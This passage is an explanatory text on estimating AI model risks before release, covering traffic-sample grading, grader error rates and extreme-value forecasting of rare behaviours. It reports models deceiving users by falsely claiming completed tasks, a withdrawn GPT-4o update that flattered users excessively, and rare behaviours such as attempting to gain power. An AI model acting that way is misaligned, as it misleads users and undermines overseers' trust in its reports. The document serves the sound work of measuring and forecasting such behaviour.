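Companies with an existing product can run a new model on prompts like those their users have already sent and grade its responses. The prompts are the unlabelled deployment inputs described earlier, and the grades supply the labels, so this is the most direct way to estimate $R_Q$ before release.

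OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports several such estimates. With web search, on prompts representative of ChatGPT traffic, GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. With reasoning turned on, they were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain one. OpenAI also estimated how often the models deceived users, for example by falsely claiming to have completed a task, and compared the models on questions designed to provoke false answers.

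| | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses in conversations representative of ChatGPT traffic | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| Confident answers about images that OpenAI had removed from the prompt | 86.7% | 9% |

GPT-5 did better on both tests, but the rate fell by a factor of almost ten on the missing images and only 2.3 on ordinary conversations. The two rows measure somewhat different behaviours, so the reductions need not match. Still, a developer who had only the designed test, with the missing images, could have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. Designed tests are good at finding a weakness, but developers need a sample of traffic to estimate how often users will meet it.

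The announcement appeared on the day of release, so it could not include a comparison of these estimates with results after release. Releasing a model can also change the inputs it receives, which is a problem for any sample collected beforehand. Users' later messages in an old conversation respond to what the old model wrote, and users would have replied differently to the new one. GPT-5 also came with a router that selects which requests get slower reasoning, so the requests that reached the reasoning model after release may not have resembled those that users had sent to o3.

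Grading is another source of error. No company can have people read every response, and a language model used as the grader makes mistakes. Suppose a grader catches 80% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. If 2% of responses are deceptive, it flags 0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 1% ≈ 2.6% of all responses. If a new model halves the true rate to 1%, the grader flags 1.8%, a drop of less than a third. False alarms make up a larger share of the flagged responses as the behaviour gets rarer, so the developer has to measure the grader's error rates on responses that people have checked.

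A sample of traffic also doesn't help forecast a behaviour that nobody grades. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering and agreeable, and had to withdraw it. Old conversations would have been available before the update, but they would have helped predict the problem only if someone had thought to score them for flattery. OpenAI later developed new evaluations of this behaviour. On prompts designed to provoke it, GPT-5 gave such replies less than 6% of the time, down from 14.5%.

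### Behaviours too rare to appear in a test

Some behaviours are so harmful that even a very low rate matters. If a developer grades 10,000 responses and finds no cases of the behaviour, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03%, by the usual 95% bound of $3/n$. Over ten million conversations, that rate would produce 3,000 cases.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of each test prompt. Instead of recording whether the behaviour occurred once, they estimate the probability $p$ that a prompt produces it. They can do this by sampling many responses or, for a specific harmful text, by computing its probability directly. Most prompts have a tiny $p$, and the risk in deployment comes mainly from the few with the highest values. The forecast uses a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with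 record floods and similar events:

1. Convert each probability to $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which spreads out the very small values.
2. Take the test prompts with the highest values. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a level $t$ is close to a straight line there, $\log\Pr(\psi > t) \approx c - at$.
3. Fit $a$ and $c$ to those prompts.
4. Among $n$ prompts, the highest value should be near the level that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, which is $\psi_n = (c + \log n)/a$. Convert it back to a probability.

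For example, suppose that among 1,000 test prompts the highest probability is one in 10,000 and the tenth highest is one in a million. This means that one prompt in 1,000 reaches a probability of one in 10,000, and one in 100 reaches at least one in a million. On the straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the base-10 exponent of the highest expected probability by 2/3, from −6 for 100 prompts to −4 for 1,000 and −2.67 for 10,000.

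| Number of prompts | Forecast of the highest probability |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

A developer who sampled one response to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly not see the behaviour. The forecast is that a million prompts would include one that produces it about once in every 15 attempts.

Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against larger sets of prompts. The behaviours included helping with dangerous chemicals and attempting to gain power. The forecasts remained useful for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as the researchers had tested. For misuse, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. This is less precise than the accuracy estimates in the previous section, but it can distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a thousand, which a test with no observed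 cases often cannot.

The larger sets came from the same source as the test prompts, so these experiments tested extrapolation to more prompts but not to different kinds of prompts. If users ask about subjects after release that the test prompts did not cover, the fitted line describes the wrong distribution. Misuse makes this likely, because people who want a harmful answer look for prompts that work and share them. A prompt that would otherwise appear once in a million prompts can then become common within days.
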